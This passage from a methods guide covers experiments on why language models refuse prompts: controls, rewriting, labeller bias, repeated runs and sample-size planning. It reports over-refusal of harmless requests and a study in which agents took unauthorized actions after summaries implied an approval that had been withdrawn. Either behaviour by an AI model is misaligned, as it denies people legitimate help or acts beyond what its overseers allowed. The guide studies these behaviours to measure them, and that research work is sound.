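| Phi-4-mini | 20.6 | 17.0 | 3.3 |

A randomly chosen synonym achieved between 67% and 89% of the fall in refusals, so most of the effect came from removing the suspect word rather than from the choice of synonym. But a drafting model had proposed all the candidates as harmless and close in meaning, so the result doesn't show that any word at all would have worked. The effect on Llama is small partly because it refused only 13% of these prompts to begin with.

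The inert edit lowered refusal slightly in every model. A researcher should subtract that drop from the drop measured after replacing the suspect word with the chosen synonym, which leaves a difference of 4 to 24 points.

The inert edits matched the suspect-word replacements in the number of words changed, but not in how much they changed the request's meaning. GPT-6 Luna judged that 33% of the suspect-word replacements in this second experiment left the request the same, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 53% did. For the inert replacements, the corresponding figures across the two experiments were 81% to 86% and 95% to 97%. On the pairs that both judges accepted, replacing the suspect word still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points, while the inert edits changed it by no more than 4. Some of the full effect may come from altered requests, but a substantial part remains when those are excluded.

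*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) used a similar control to study AI agents that continue a task from an earlier agent's summary. Some summaries implied an approval that the task's history did not support, for instance because someone had withdrawn it. When the researchers neutralized such sentences, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. With a control that made the same number of edits, there were 25. The total barely changed, but the control lowered the number of unauthorized actions in six cases and raised it in eight. Some of these changes were probably due to chance. Still, an average change near zero doesn't show that an edit had no effect on any single prompt. In a smaller preliminary set, there were 16 unauthorized actions in 36 runs with the control edit, compared with 11 with the original summaries, a difference that chance could easily produce.

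### When another model does the rewriting

Some features, such as tone or a stated motive, run through a whole prompt, and researchers often have a language model rewrite the prompt to change them. The rewriter usually also makes changes it wasn't told to make. It may correct typos, shorten sentences or make the tone more formal, and any of these changes could affect whether the tested model refuses.

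In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 change one feature at a time in requests for help with research misconduct. They chose 50 prompts for each of four features, and Fable refused to rewrite 40 of the 200. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the other 160 rewrites had changed the intended feature and preserved the other features most closely linked to refusal, and 116 passed. Eight models responded to the original and rewritten versions of these prompts.

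| Change | Prompts | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction becomes a question about whether the action is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| The request states the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| The request states the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| The goal changes from misleading others to improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% |

The check covered only nine features, so it could miss changes in length, tone or spelling. The study doesn't describe a control arm in which Fable reworded prompts without changing their features. Rewording alone is unlikely to raise refusal by 36 points, but it could plausibly explain the 8-point rise after adding a motive. If prompts were lost because Fable refused to rewrite the most blatant requests, the results apply only to milder ones.

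The largest effect might also be due to how the judges classified replies. When a prompt asks whether something is acceptable, a model that replies "No, that would be misconduct" has answered the question. But the judges in this study had to decide whether a reply refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct, so they would probably have counted this answer as a refusal.

A control rewrite would measure the effect of rewording. The same model rewrites the prompt a second time, with an instruction to rephrase it but keep the feature. The researcher then compares refusal between the two rewrites and leaves the original prompt out of the comparison. Campbell and colleagues needed this control in their authorization test.

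The control works only if both instructions lead to similar incidental changes. A model asked to rephrase a prompt may change nearly every sentence, while one asked to delete a claim may leave most of them unchanged. The researcher should therefore count the words each rewrite changes and compare the rewrites' readability. Feldman and colleagues, for example, had a separate model score each altered text from 0 to 3 for coherence and fluency.

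#### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting each text twice so that the rewriter's incidental changes cancel out. They studied reward models, which score answers and help to train language models, and wanted to know whether properties such as length or positive tone raise the score. The same steps can be used for refusal:

1. Start with a prompt $x$ that has the feature.
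2. Have a model remove the feature and change nothing else. Call the result $x_0$.
3. Have the same model put the feature back into $x_0$. Call this version $x_{01}$.
4. Compare how often the model under test refuses $x_{01}$ and $x_0$.

Suppose the feature adds $\tau$ to the refusal rate, and passing a prompt through the rewriter adds $e$, whichever instruction it gets. If the refusal rate with neither is $a$, then

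$$p(x) = a + \tau, \qquad p(x_0) = a + e, \qquad p(x_{01}) = a + \tau + e.$$

Comparing the original with a single rewrite gives $p(x) - p(x_0) = \tau - e$, which is wrong by $e$. Comparing the two rewrites gives

$$p(x_{01}) - p(x_0) = \tau.$$

In an invented example, a model refuses 50% of prompts that claim authorization, 35% after a rewriter removes the claim, and 39% after the rewriter restores it. Comparing the original prompts with those missing the claim suggests that the claim raises refusal by 15 points, but comparing the two rewritten versions suggests that it adds only 4 and that the rewriter's incidental changes account for the other 11.

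Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. Across the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typos, while that of the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

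The error can be worse in refusal studies that only remove features. A single rewrite gives $\tau - e$ when it removes the feature and $\tau + e$ when it adds the feature to a prompt that lacks it. If a study has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, with the same $\tau$ and $e$ for each, the errors cancel in the average. A study that only removes claims of authorization, for example, keeps the whole error.

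Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions about the rewriter's incidental changes. These changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature, and they must have the same effect on the outcome whether or not the feature is present. The second assumption is doubtful for refusal rates near 0% or 100% because of floor and ceiling effects, so this method also works best on prompts with intermediate rates.

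Restoring a feature is harder than removing it, because the rewriter no longer has the original wording. It might restore a student's "I'm on the blue team" as "I have written authorization", which is a stronger claim. The researcher can specify the claim in her instruction, but then she measures the effect of that claim instead of the student's. The rewriter may also refuse to remove or restore the feature, and the researcher then has to drop that prompt from every arm. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

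### The logic of negative controls

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they can't assign treatments. Suppose people who had a flu vaccine are less likely to die in winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, which the vaccine can't prevent, then health or habits probably explain part of the difference in deaths. Broken bones are the negative control in this example. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term in epidemiology and took the idea from laboratory experiments, which often include a condition without the key ingredient.

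*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control. It must have no causal link of its own to the outcome, or to the exposure if the control is itself an outcome, and it must be open to the same biases as the comparison of interest. In an insertion experiment, the neutral text should therefore lack the suspected feature but match the inserted sentence in everything else that could change refusal, such as length, position and the interruption to the prompt. An unchanged prompt meets only the first condition. Random tokens come closer, but their oddness may cause refusals that a real sentence would not.

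Researchers seldom explain why a negative control should share the biases of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% did so. In a refusal study, researchers could often do this in a sentence or two, for example by stating that the neutral text and the target are both 14-token statements about the user and appear in the same place.

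A control that leaves refusal unchanged can still mislead. A neutral sentence might raise refusal by making the prompt longer and lower it by making the user sound ordinary, and these effects could cancel. The control would then hide an effect of length that may remain in the target sentence, if that sentence doesn't also make the user sound ordinary. A control that changes refusal is also ambiguous. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) points out that bias in the control comparison need not mean bias in the main one. For example, a model could refuse the strings of digits in Desyatirikov's tests for a reason unrelated to the target.

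### Checking that a control is inert

To call a text neutral is to predict that it won't change how often the model refuses, and a pilot experiment can test that prediction. The researcher inserts candidate texts into a separate set of host prompts and measures the change in refusal rate. The prompts need to be separate because the candidate that changes refusal least will do so partly by chance. If the researcher picked it using the main prompts, it would look more inert there than it really is.

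A small study can easily miss a real effect, yet many studies call a control inert because its effect was not statistically significant. Suppose a researcher runs 10 host prompts 10 times in each arm, and the model refuses about half the time. Randomness in the replies alone gives the difference between two arms a standard error of about 7 points, so an observed rise of 10 points in the refusal rate would not be significant ($p \approx 0.16$).

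An equivalence test requires the researcher to show that the control's effect is negligible. Before the pilot, she chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest change she is willing to ignore. At the 5% level, the control passes if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction.

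With a margin of 5 points, the control fails in the small study because the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points. Suppose a larger pilot runs 50 host prompts 20 times in each arm and finds a change of 1 point. Its interval runs from about −2.7 to 4.7 points, so the control passes with a margin of 5 points but would fail with a margin of 3.

The margin should be small compared with the effect the main experiment is meant to detect. In the first replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, every confidence interval for the inert edit included zero, but one ran from −0.2 to 4.1 points. An uncertainty of 4 points hardly matters when refusals fall by 28 points, but it would be too large for a model whose refusals fell by only 3.

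When Meguimtsop and Acuna rewrote requests to change their goal, refusal fell by a non-significant 3 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.6 to a rise of 5.8. In the same study's corpus analysis, requests framed as improving a document had a refusal rate 7 points lower. The rewriting result settles very little because it is compatible with both that difference and no effect.

Zhang and colleagues show how to report a missed margin. In an experiment that pushed activations away from refusal, they wanted to rule out a rise of more than 0.02 in a score for how harmful the replies were. They fixed this margin before generating any replies. The score rose by 0.005, and the confidence interval included zero. But the upper bound for their test was 0.024, above the margin, so they reported that the check had failed.

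A control can also look inert because the whole experiment is insensitive. If the method for counting refusals misses most of them, neutral and target texts will both seem to have little effect. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that shrink effects towards zero in this way, and that positive controls may work better. In a refusal study, a positive control could be a text that reliably raised refusal of the same host prompts in earlier tests. If it has no effect in the new experiment, the neutral text's lack of effect is not evidence that the neutral text is inert.

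### No text is neutral for every model

A control text that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another, because models react to different words. When Zhang and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each pushed a model towards refusal, the rank correlation between the Qwen3.5-4B list and those of the other seven models ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

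A word's effect also depends on the host prompts. On harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, "meth" was at the 98th percentile of words for pushing the model towards refusal, but it was only at the 42nd percentile on harmless prompts that the model nearly always answered. A pilot therefore has to use the same model and the same kind of prompt as the main experiment, and its result may not hold after the model is updated.

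If a researcher uses many control texts, no single one has to be perfectly neutral. In survey experiments, researchers show some participants an irrelevant text as a placebo. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, recommend averaging over a large collection of placebos when nobody knows exactly which side effects a placebo has to match. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate such a collection.

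The average effect of several supposedly neutral texts can be zero even when none of them is neutral. For example, half may raise refusal by 10 points while the other half lower it by 10. Bots and colleagues warn about this and mention a suggestion to rank the controls beforehand by how well they seem to meet the assumptions. A study should also report the result for every neutral text, since the spread shows how much an arbitrary choice of text can change refusal.

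The target's effect can then be compared with that spread. Epidemiologists do something similar when they use the estimates from many negative controls in place of the usual assumption that a true null effect is centred on zero. If the neutral texts change refusal by $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ after allowing for sampling error, and the target changes it by $\hat\tau$ with standard error $s$, the test statistic is

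$$z = \frac{\hat\tau - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}.$$

Suppose the target raises refusal by 9 points with a standard error of 2. Testing this effect against zero gives $z = 4.5$, which is very strong evidence. But if neutral texts raise refusal by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, testing the target against them gives $z = 1.9$, just short of significance at the 5% level. This calculation assumes that the effects of neutral texts are normally distributed, and estimating their standard deviation well takes a few dozen texts. The original demonstrations in epidemiology used 37 and 67 controls.

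A simpler test is to rank the target text and the neutral texts by refusal rate. If the target were no different from 19 neutral texts, it would have a one in 20 chance of producing the highest rate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the refusal rates for the ten harm words don't overlap with those for the ten neutral words, so the effect would have appeared whichever of those neutral words they had used.

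## Measuring refusal without bias

To calculate a refusal rate, a researcher needs a rule for what counts as a refusal and a labeller, a person or program that applies the rule to each reply. Labelling errors do limited damage if they are equally common in every arm of the experiment, but if they are more common in one arm, they can look exactly like an effect of the inserted text.

### What counts as a refusal

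Many replies are neither a plain refusal nor a full answer. The doctor who asked for a summary of her toxicology note might receive any of the following.

| Outcome | Possible reply to the doctor |
|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I can't help with content about drug overdoses." |
| Partial answer | A summary that leaves out the drugs and doses |
| Deflection | Advice to ask a senior colleague, with no summary and no statement of refusal |
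| Refusal followed by compliance | "I can't discuss overdoses," and then the full three-line summary |
| Incoherent output | Scraps of the note in no particular order |

Studies classify these replies differently. In their harm-word experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the assistant said it was refusing, even if it then did the task. They did not count warnings, disclaimers or silent changes of subject. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted replies to 876 harmful prompts into "refuse", "partial" and "comply", and included redirecting the user on safety grounds under "refuse". A deflection could therefore count as a refusal for Larsen but not for Zhang and colleagues.

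The choice of rule can change the result considerably. One of Larsen's judges labelled 80% of the replies from two models as refusals and another 11% as partial answers, so the refusal rate is either 80% or 92%, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals. An inserted sentence could also turn explicit refusals into deflections, which would lower the explicit refusal rate even though users would still get no help. Researchers can guard against this by recording the detailed category of every reply and reporting the refusal rate under more than one rule.

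AI agents can also refuse halfway through a task. Hadeliya and colleagues separated immediate refusals from those that came after the agent had used at least one tool. An agent that refuses late may already have done part of the harm, and a refused task could still earn partial credit in their scoring.

### How well labellers agree

The simplest labeller, which Campbell and colleagues used, searches replies for set phrases such as "I can't help". It always gives the same text the same label, but it ignores context. A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that labels a reply according to a given rule. Researchers usually check these three methods against the labels of human readers, though human readers also disagree with one another.

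Zhang and colleagues compared seven automatic labellers with human labels on 2,250 replies to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal. GuardReasoner-8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content and refusals, performed best. The table shows its result alongside agreement figures for other labellers.

| Study | Labeller | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GuardReasoner-8B | Human labels | 95.1% | 0.90 |
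| Zhang and colleagues | Three model judges | One another | not given | 0.98 |
| Larsen | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One human annotator | Another | 97.9% | not given |

These studies used different replies and different rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Larsen's two judges have a low kappa despite agreeing on 89% of replies because refusals were so common. Kappa is

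$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Judges who assigned labels at random, with the same frequencies as Larsen's, would already agree on 71% of replies.

Most of the disagreements were also in the same direction. Llama labelled as refusals 2,520 replies that Claude labelled as partial answers or compliance, while the reverse happened 203 times. A study that used Llama as the judge in one arm and Claude in the other would find refusal rates almost 7 points apart, even if the two sets of replies were identical.

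The three judges in the second row were GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. They probably agreed so well because they only had to decide whether the reply contained a statement of refusal, not how helpful the rest was. But all the replies in that test came from Qwen3.5-4B, and a judge that works for one model can fail for another. Hadeliya and colleagues switched their judge from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano after the two made nearly identical decisions on a validation set. GPT-4.1-nano then missed many of GPT-5's refusals, because GPT-5 often proposed a harmless alternative instead of saying no. For GPT-5's replies, the researchers went back to GPT-4o and told it explicitly to count such deflections as refusals.

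Judges that agree can still share the same mistakes, so one check is to test a judge on replies whose correct label is known. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with a judge meant to detect successful attacks on a model's safety training. They gave it replies to ordinary harmless requests, with no attack involved, and it reported a successful attack in 61% to 70% of cases, in effect detecting that the model had answered.

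Their refusal judge had a different fault, which was that it labelled a reply as a refusal when the model had only repeated the prompt. The researchers recalculated each result without such replies and discarded any result that changed by more than its margin of error. Of the twelve measurement faults they list, six made the models look safer than they were. They suggest that such faults tend to go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for a bug when a result is reassuring.

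### How a labeller can create an effect

Let $r$ be the true refusal rate in an arm, $m$ the share of refusals that the labeller misses, and $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. The observed refusal rate is

$$q = r(1 - m) + (1 - r)f.$$

Suppose a researcher inserts a sentence about malware into one set of prompts and a neutral sentence into the same prompts in another arm. The model refuses 10% of the time in both. The labeller is a phrase search that finds every refusal, but its list includes "malicious", a word that often appears in perfectly good answers about malware. It wrongly flags 5% of the answers in the neutral arm and 25% of those in the malware arm. The observed rates are

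$$q_{\text{neutral}} = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14.5\%,$$
$$q_{\text{malware}} = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.25 = 32.5\%.$$

The experiment produces an estimated effect of 18 points when the true effect is zero. Running more prompts would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong estimate.

If the classifier misses a fraction $m$ of refusals and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of other replies in both arms, the observed difference in refusal rates is the true difference multiplied by $1 - m - f$. Errors at equal rates therefore shrink a real effect but can't create one. On the XSTest replies, GuardReasoner-8B missed 4.1% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5.8% of other replies. With those error rates in both arms, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 18.

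A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the observed rate:

$$r = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

To estimate $m$ and $f$, she has people label a random sample of replies. She needs a separate sample for each arm, as the malware example shows. With each arm's own error rates, the formula gives 10% in both. If she instead pools the arms and uses the average false-alarm rate of 15%, the corrected rates are about −1% and 21%, and the false effect grows from 18 points to 21. This problem doesn't show up in an overall agreement figure, like those in the table above, because that figure also averages over the arms. The confidence interval for the corrected effect should include the sampling error in the estimates of $m$ and $f$.

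#### Hiding the arm from the judge

The inserted text can also influence a model judge. A judge that is shown "fentanyl" in the prompt may be more likely to label a cautious reply a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues had their judges ignore the inserted padding for a similar reason, so that the labels would reflect only the task and the agent's response.

In every arm, the researcher can show the judge the reply and the original host prompt, blanking out the inserted words wherever the reply repeats them. She should also mix replies from all arms in random order and remove anything that identifies the arm, such as a file name. Showing the original prompt works when the insertion leaves the request unchanged; otherwise, the judge may mistake a sensible reply to the altered request for a deflection. For explicit refusals, the reply alone is often enough.

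Blinding can't prevent every error that differs between arms. In the malware example, the word "malicious" is in the answers, so hiding the prompt wouldn't prevent the error. People can find it only by checking labels separately in each arm.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with a second labeller that works differently. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a suspect word in prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, refusal fell by 27.7 points measured with their model judge and by 28.6 points measured with GuardReasoner-8B. An error specific to one labeller is unlikely to explain an effect that appears with both.

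### When the same prompt gets different replies

Running each prompt several times shows how much its label varies by chance. Larsen ran his 876 harmful prompts on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Over all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model.

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures. In five runs at temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so its replies should in principle be identical, but 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still received more than one label. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 for 73.4%. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the hardware cause this variation. A single run at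 temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable result.

Some of the label changes came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, 154 prompts each produced five identical replies, yet the Claude judge gave those replies mixed labels for nine of the prompts. For Llama, this happened with only 1 of 643 such prompts. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Setting the judge's temperature to zero and labelling each distinct reply once would reduce this noise.

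The definition of refusal also affects how often labels change. With three labels (refusal, partial answer and compliance), 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, averaged over the four models. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. More than half of the instability therefore came from replies moving between refusal and partial answer.

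These shares also depend on the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs don't all agree is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

A prompt with a 2% refusal rate has about a 10% chance of being refused at least once in five runs and a 33% chance in 20. A study with more runs will therefore find more "unstable" prompts even if the models behave identically.

Instability was concentrated in certain topics. In Llama 3.1, the most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned topics by keyword, so they are approximate. He also tested only small models and harmful prompts, so the figures may not apply to larger models or to over-refusal.

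One run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate over a large set of prompts, because chance refusals and chance answers balance out. The estimate still varies by chance. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the difference in refusal rate between the two kinds changed by 1 to 6 points. Larsen concludes that a reliable safety evaluation needs more than one run per prompt, which is right for judging individual prompts. At temperature 1, one run of Llama 3.1 matched the most common label from five runs for only 90.3% of prompts.

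### Selecting prompts after one refusal

Random variation does cause bias when a researcher uses the first run to decide which prompts to study. Suppose she has 1,000 prompts. The model refuses 200 of them half the time and the other 800 only 2% of the time. One run produces about

$$200 \times 0.50 + 800 \times 0.02 = 116$$

refusals. She collects these 116 prompts and runs them again without changing a word. About 100 come from the first group and 16 from the second, so she can expect

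$$100 \times 0.50 + 16 \times 0.02 \approx 50$$

refusals. The refusal rate in her collection has fallen from 100% to 43%, although neither the prompts nor the model changed.

If she had edited the prompts before the second run, the edit would have appeared to cause the whole drop in refusals. Suppose the edited prompts produce 35 refusals. Compared with the original 116, the edit seems to have prevented 81 refusals, or 70%. But the unedited prompts would produce only 50 refusals in a new run, so the edit prevented about 15, lowering the refusal rate by 13 percentage points.

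Choosing prompts more strictly doesn't solve the problem. If she keeps only prompts that the model refused in two runs out of two, she is left with about 50, nearly all from the first group. The model still refuses those only half the time, so a third run would produce about 25 refusals. In general, if $p_i$ is the refusal rate of prompt $i$, the expected refusal rate when she reruns prompts selected after one refusal is

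$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i},$$

which is below 100% unless the model always refuses every prompt it ever refuses.

The remedy is to rerun the original prompts alongside the edited ones and ignore the replies used for selection. Chance then affects both arms equally, because they start from the same set of prompts. The result still applies only to prompts like those selected. In this example, the collection leaves out about 100 prompts that the model refuses half the time but happened to answer in the first run.

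### Blocks and fallback models

A researcher who uses a commercial model through its provider's API may receive refusals that the model did not write. Anthropic describes three cases in its documentation for the Claude models. If the model itself declines, the reply is ordinary text. If a safety classifier stops the reply, the response carries the stop reason "refusal". If the request fails an initial check, such as one for copyright, the API returns an error code in the 400 range.

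The second case is easy to mislabel. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the blocked request counts as successful, but the response has no text and the category "cyber", as in Desyatirikov's watermark tests. A phrase search would find no refusal in an empty reply and might count it as an answer, so the researcher needs to save the stop reason and the category as well as the text. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation can change, so a program shouldn't rely on it.

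OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to some models if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above certain thresholds. Requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". This breaks the experiment's assumption that earlier trials don't affect later ones. If the target prompts run first and trigger the block, the neutral prompts will return errors that their own text did not cause. A researcher should mix the order of target and neutral prompts, stop when such errors appear, and treat the affected runs as missing instead of as refusals.

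Some systems pass a blocked request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can name a second model in the request, which the interface will then try automatically. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that ChatGPT switched emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a separate, more conservative model without users asking for it. An inserted sentence about grief could therefore affect refusal by changing which model answers.

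Fallback can also hide an effect. Suppose a filter blocks 30% of prompts in the target arm and none in the neutral arm, and the model refuses 10% of the prompts that reach it. Without fallback, the total refusal rates are

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 37\%$$

in the target arm and 10% in the neutral arm. If a second model receives the blocked prompts and refuses 10% of them, the rate is 10% in both arms and the 27-point effect disappears.

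For someone who wants a summary, a block by a filter is as unhelpful as a refusal by the model, so the combined rate of blocks and refusals is the right measure of how the product behaves. A claim about the model requires counting them separately. Even then, comparing only the prompts that got past the filter can mislead, because the filter may have removed the ones the model was most likely to refuse. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers without a filter.

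### Telling refusal from confusion

A model may also decline because the inserted text has left it unable to do the task, and the reason it gives isn't always the real one. von Recum and colleagues abandoned their plan to sort refusals into categories that don't overlap, because one request can give a model several reasons to refuse. For example, a model without image tools that is asked for a graphic picture has a policy reason to refuse and also can't draw.

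A better test includes a harmless task in every arm. Tests that present harmful requests in an unusual format usually report only how often a model refuses those requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added harmless requests on the same topics, with 100 prompts of each kind, and measured the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, unusual format | Harmless, unusual format |
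|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

In the unusual format, Llama refused every request, harmful or not, while Qwen still answered most of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would therefore make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen. The instructions that came with the format caused most of the change in Llama's refusals. When the same instructions surrounded ordinary text, Llama already refused 83% of the harmless requests.

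A model may refuse harmless requests even when it can read them, so the researchers also tested whether each model could read the format. All four could read at least 88% of it, so inability to read can't account for Llama's refusals. In a second format, Mistral refused every request, harmful and harmless, but it could not read any of the text. Counting those replies as safety refusals would have given it a perfect score on the harmful requests.

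In an experiment on hospital notes, the harmless task could be to state the patient's date of admission. Suppose a long insertion makes the model refuse to summarize the note 20 percentage points more often. If the model also fails to give the date 20 points more often, the insertion has probably disrupted its reading of the note. If it gives the date as reliably as before, general confusion is much less likely to explain the refusals, which probably have to do with the summary itself.

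## Planning a complete experiment

Suppose an archive uses a language model to summarise long documents on local history. Its staff suspect that the model refuses when a document describes an old poisoning, even if only one paragraph in fifty is about it. The documents are harmless, so these would be over-refusals. A researcher testing this suspicion has to design most of the experiment before running any of it.

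### Starting from the archive's log

The log of past requests is a corpus, so it can't show that mentions of poisoning cause the refusals. It can supply a feature to test, as well as documents and passages that people actually use.

She divides the log at random into two halves, as Egami and colleagues recommend, and searches one half for features that predict refusal. Descriptions of poisonings are among the strongest predictors. She draws host documents at random from the other half, leaving out any that already describe a poisoning, and keeps each request as the staff typed it. The target passages are real paragraphs about poisonings, taken from documents in the same half that she doesn't use as hosts.

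Keeping exploration and testing separate can require many new prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 96 prompts and 48 words to find the direction in the activations that they linked to refusal, then excluded all of them from later tests. This removed 66 of the 130 prompts in one test, and they had to add 72 new ones.

### Fixing the design

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | A paragraph about a historical poisoning makes this model refuse to summarise a long harmless document more often than a harmless paragraph on the same topic does |
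| Hosts | 96 documents of 3,000 to 6,000 words |
| Passages | 24 paragraphs of about 150 tokens, each with its own comparison texts of the same length |
| Position | The paragraph break nearest the middle of the document |
| Arms | Original, random text, unrelated coherent text, harmless same-topic text, target |
| Model | One dated version, with the archive's own settings |
| Outcome | Share of replies that decline to summarise, with filter blocks recorded separately |
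| Main analysis | Refusal with the target minus refusal with the same-topic text, with a 95% confidence interval that allows for variation between documents and between passages |

These choices also limit how far the results generalize. Results from the middle of a document may not hold at the end, where Zhang and colleagues found that harm words had larger effects, and results from text about local history may not hold for medical notes.

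*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the quantity under study. Setting it to zero is therefore a poor way to get by with one run per document. At temperature zero, the model might never refuse a document that it otherwise refuses 45% of the time, and might always refuse one that it otherwise refuses 55% of the time. A passage that raised the rate from 45% to 55% would then appear to raise it by 100 percentage points. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, going to temperature zero triples the variance between questions.

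### Five arms and what each comparison permits

The refusal rates below are invented.

| Arm | Inserted text | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 4% |
| Random text | Random tokens | 9% |
| Unrelated coherent text | How a piano tuner works | 6% |
| Harmless same-topic text | How Victorian glassmakers used arsenic | 11% |
| Target | How a Victorian cook killed her employer with arsenic | 31% |

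Subtracting each of the other rates from the target's rate gives four contrasts, and each permits a different sentence.

| Comparison | Difference | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 − 4 = 27 points | Adding these passages makes the model refuse more often, for whatever reason. |
| Random text | 31 − 9 = 22 points | The passages raise refusal more than meaningless text of the same length in the same place. |
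| Unrelated coherent text | 31 − 6 = 25 points | The passages raise refusal more than readable prose on another subject. |
| Harmless same-topic text | 31 − 11 = 20 points | Describing a poisoning raises refusal more than discussing the same poison harmlessly. |

The archive's staff mainly need to know the 27-point increase, because that is how much more often they get no summary. The researcher's claim depends on 20 of those points. Harmless text about arsenic accounts for the other 7, with 2 coming from adding unrelated prose and 5 from changing its subject to arsenic.

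The contrast with random text is smaller than the one with unrelated prose because the random tokens caused some refusals of their own. Unrelated prose is also an imperfect control because it may fit the surrounding document less well than the target does. A paragraph about piano tuning may look out of place in the history of a village, while a paragraph about a local crime fits in. The same-topic text comes closest to fitting the document as well as the target does.

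Even the 20 points don't show that the effect is specific to poisoning, because each target passage also describes a killing and the glassmaking text does not. If the claim is about poisoning rather than violent death in general, the experiment needs a sixth arm in which, for example, the cook shoots her employer.

### How many documents

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect has a stated size. The researcher wants 80% power to detect a 10-point effect, which is the smallest that would matter to the archive. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the standard error can be at most

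$$\frac{0.10}{2.80} \approx 0.036.$$

She plans for refusal rates of 10% and 20% in the two arms. The true effect will differ between documents, and she assumes a standard deviation of $\sigma_h = 0.25$, or 25 points. Replies also vary from run to run. For one run in each arm, this noise has a variance of about

$$s^2 = 0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.25.$$

With $N$ documents and $K$ runs per document in each arm, the variance of the estimated effect is

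$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\sigma_h^2 + s^2/K}{N}.$$

Setting this equal to the square of the required standard error gives

$$N = \frac{0.0625 + 0.25}{0.0357^2} \approx 245$$

documents with one run per arm, or

$$N = \frac{0.0625 + 0.025}{0.0357^2} \approx 69$$

with ten.

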